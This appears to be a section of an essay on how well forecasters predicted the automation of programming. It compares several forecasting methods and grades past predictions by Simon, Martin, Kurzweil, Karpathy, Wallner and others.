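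Forecasters who reason this way therefore need to check two things they usually don't: whether the event requires removing the obstacle, and whether another method could avoid it. The second is hard to judge impartially, because the people who know an obstacle best have usually spent years on the method that runs into it.

### Splitting the job into tasks

It is much easier to imagine a machine writing a test or tracing a crash than doing a software engineer's whole job. According to research summarised by Armstrong and Sotala, one condition for experts to perform well is that the problem can be broken into parts. Dividing a job also prevents the common mistake of assuming that once a machine does the most visible part, the rest will follow immediately.

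The rest may take a long time because a job isn't fully automated until its last task is. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and each has an independent 90% chance of being automated by 2030. The chance that all ten will be is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In reality the tasks aren't independent, since one better model can help with all of them, so the true chance would be higher.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock used this approach in 2018 to predict that companies would redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. That prediction has held up well for programmers.

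But splitting a job into tasks doesn't provide a date, because somebody still has to judge when a machine will manage each task, and combining bad guesses doesn't necessarily produce a good one. The method can also lose good evidence. Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations, for example, left out their own argument about learning from databases of code.

A list of tasks also describes the job as it was before automation. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that as agents take on more complex work, they create more decisions that depend on what a particular organisation or person knows. If so, a forecaster who assumes the job will end once machines can do every task on a list from 2018 may predict that end too early.

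### Sixty years of early promises

By 2017, people had been promising automatic programming for about 60 years. Gottschlich and colleagues recall that the first paper on FORTRAN said the aim was to produce "as good programs as human coders (but without the errors)". But programmers used FORTRAN to write larger programs, which still had errors.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that programming was far more likely to die out as an occupation than to become a powerful one, because computers would learn to program themselves. He also expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of doing any job in an organisation, but they were still far from this in 1985.

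James Martin, a British computing consultant, made a more practical argument in his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*. The number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so people would have to use most computers at least partly without programmers' help. He expected office workers to build what they needed with simpler tools. Many did, especially with spreadsheets, so Martin was partly right. But demand for other software kept growing, and the United States still had about 1.4 million programmers and developers in 2014.

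A sceptic in 2017 could reasonably have said that this promise had a terrible record and that its latest supporters had no better evidence. We can put a number on that argument with Laplace's rule, which Grilo used to test Metaculus. If 60 years have passed without the event, then:

Chance of the event within n years = n / (n + 61)

This forecast gives a 6% chance by 2021, 13% by 2026 and 50% only by 2078. It looks sensible so far if automated programming means doing a software job end to end. It was very bad for writing short functions, which was automated after about four years instead of the predicted 61. On that definition, it would rank below every dated forecast that has come true.

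Simon and, to some extent, Martin forecast that machines would do whole jobs. Their failures were much weaker evidence about a machine that writes ten lines and leaves the rest to a person. Conditions had also changed since 1960, when computers had very little power by modern standards and there was no enormous public collection of code to learn from. These changes didn't prove that the next attempt would succeed, but they were a good reason not to treat all 60 years as repetitions of the same experiment.

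Billings and colleagues reasoned from past failures more carefully. They asked why new languages for supercomputers had failed, saw that the reasons didn't apply to machine-generated code, and correctly predicted that it would be adopted quickly.

### How hard does it sound?

Someone who has worked in a field for 20 years has watched many projects succeed and many others stall, so they may have a good sense of how hard a new one is, even if they can't explain it. Ignoring that judgment because it comes without an argument would waste a lot of knowledge.

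The accuracy of a forecast probably depends on what makes the task difficult. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely by decades. Insight is much harder to date. Armstrong and Sotala's example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859.

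Codex required both a new idea and a lot of routine work. The idea was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. After that, much of the work consisted of training larger models on more text and code. A researcher answering the survey in 2016 couldn't have known that the missing idea was a year away, or that it would reduce so much of the remaining problem to routine work.

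The surveys don't record how people reached their answers, but Alexander makes a good case that many based them on how hard each task sounded. That would explain why the median forecast for quicksort was ten years away in both 2016 and 2019. He compares this to "Platt's law", a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years off. A 30-year forecast sounds neither naive nor defeatist, and the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be checked.

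Armstrong and Sotala found a similar cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years. In a reanalysis by field, published with Grace's correction, Armstrong found that 54% of people working on artificial general intelligence had predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. So this last group was less inclined to predict dates in that range than the original paper suggested.

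How hard a task seemed was an even worse guide to the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to write simple Python by 2026. When Alexander graded the forecasts, AI could write Python but still couldn't beat the best Angry Birds players. Programming sounds hard because people need training to do it, but AI had billions of lines of code to learn from. Researchers had little chance to correct such mistakes, because most forecasts took years to come due. Armstrong and Sotala identify feedback as one of the most important conditions for good expert judgment.

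### Many ideas or one?

Any of the five approaches can go wrong when a forecaster relies on it for everything. In a 2005 book, Tetlock reported on forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. He called those who explained the world with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. As Muehlhauser explains, the questions had fixed sets of possible answers, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing. But few forecasts for more than five years ahead had come due by 2005, and none of the forecasts were about programming.

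The programmer Dan Luu reached a similar conclusion about technology. He took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough, and looked at how they had reasoned:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Main method, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Expecting quantum physics, computers and biotechnology to solve everything |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential growth, with generous rounding |
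| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Extending trends, with less rounding |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Betting against other people's unlikely predictions |

Yegge and Caplan weren't on the Wikipedia list. Luu added them because he remembered that they had good records, so their better results partly reflect how he chose them. Caplan's perfect score is also weak evidence of skill, because he mostly made easy predictions that surprising things wouldn't happen. The blog Cold Takes gives a more favorable assessment of an older group of futurists, including Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, but acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good record.

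Kurzweil's 7% accuracy is far below the 86% his supporters claim, and his record shows that extrapolating a trend is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and predicted that within a decade it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

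The coding record only partly supports the warning about single big ideas. Relying on one seems risky, but it doesn't reliably lead to wrong forecasts. Warden believed that neural networks would replace ordinary software, which led him to expect programmers to become trainers of networks. The people who believed in larger models also relied on one big idea, and they recognised the importance of GPT-3 before almost anyone else.

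Luu's other finding, that deep knowledge helps, doesn't fit these forecasts very well either. Specialists in program synthesis knew the most about automated programming, but their expertise was mostly in search. Wallner had trained a small network that wrote code piece by piece, and he made one of the best forecasts. In hindsight he had the relevant knowledge, but in 2018 it would have been strange to trust his tutorial about web pages over Gottschlich and colleagues.

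### Wrong date, wrong order, wrong route

A forecaster can be wrong about when events will happen, how they rank in difficulty, or which method will produce them.

Under Mullins's 30% rule, three of the nine forecasts that we can judge were successful: Wallner's, Gartner's if pilot projects count, and the 2019 survey's date for finding a serious vulnerability. That is 33%, close to the 37% that Mullins found for long-range technology forecasts. We judged one of the nine, the Oak Ridge prediction about most code, by the date when Claude's share of the code at Anthropic passed half. The successes looked three to five years ahead and the failures five to 22, which fits the finding by Fye and colleagues that shorter forecasts are more accurate. Five of the six failures gave dates that were too late, whereas Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in general were as likely to be too early as too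 late.

Fewer people predicted the order of events, but those who did were often right. Karpathy's rule was that neural networks would advance first where results were easy to test. This correctly implies that they would improve at contest problems before large codebases, and at both before finding out what a customer wants.

| Forecaster | Date | Order of difficulty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Three to five years too late for simple Python, depending on how the answers are combined | Right to put Python before mathematics, wrong about Angry Birds | None given |
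| Billings and colleagues | Much too late for short programs | None given | Mostly wrong: DeepCoder and code generated from diagrams |
| Karpathy | None given | Right: tasks with cheap tests first | Wrong for programming: networks replace code |
| Wallner | About right | None given | Right: a network writes code piece by piece |
| Gottschlich and colleagues | None given | Right: simple algorithms before contest problems | Partly right: learning from GitHub, but with search |
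| Frey and Osborne, in their text | None given | None given | Right: learning from large databases of code |

Which error matters most depends on what the forecast is for. A university deciding how many programmers to train only needs to know when programming will be automated. A student choosing a research topic in 2017 needed to know which methods would work. One who correctly expected machines to write short functions by 2021, but thought they would do it by search, might have spent four years on the wrong methods.

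The route a forecaster expected also affects how much credit an accurate date deserves. Aaronson recalls that in 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was astonished when Aaronson suggested that human-level AI might take thousands of years. Yudkowsky now looks much closer to the truth, but according to Aaronson, he expected AI to come from a revolutionary discovery rather than from larger neural networks. A commenter on Aaronson's blog concluded that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. Warden could soon be in Yudkowsky's position, with an accurate date but the wrong route.
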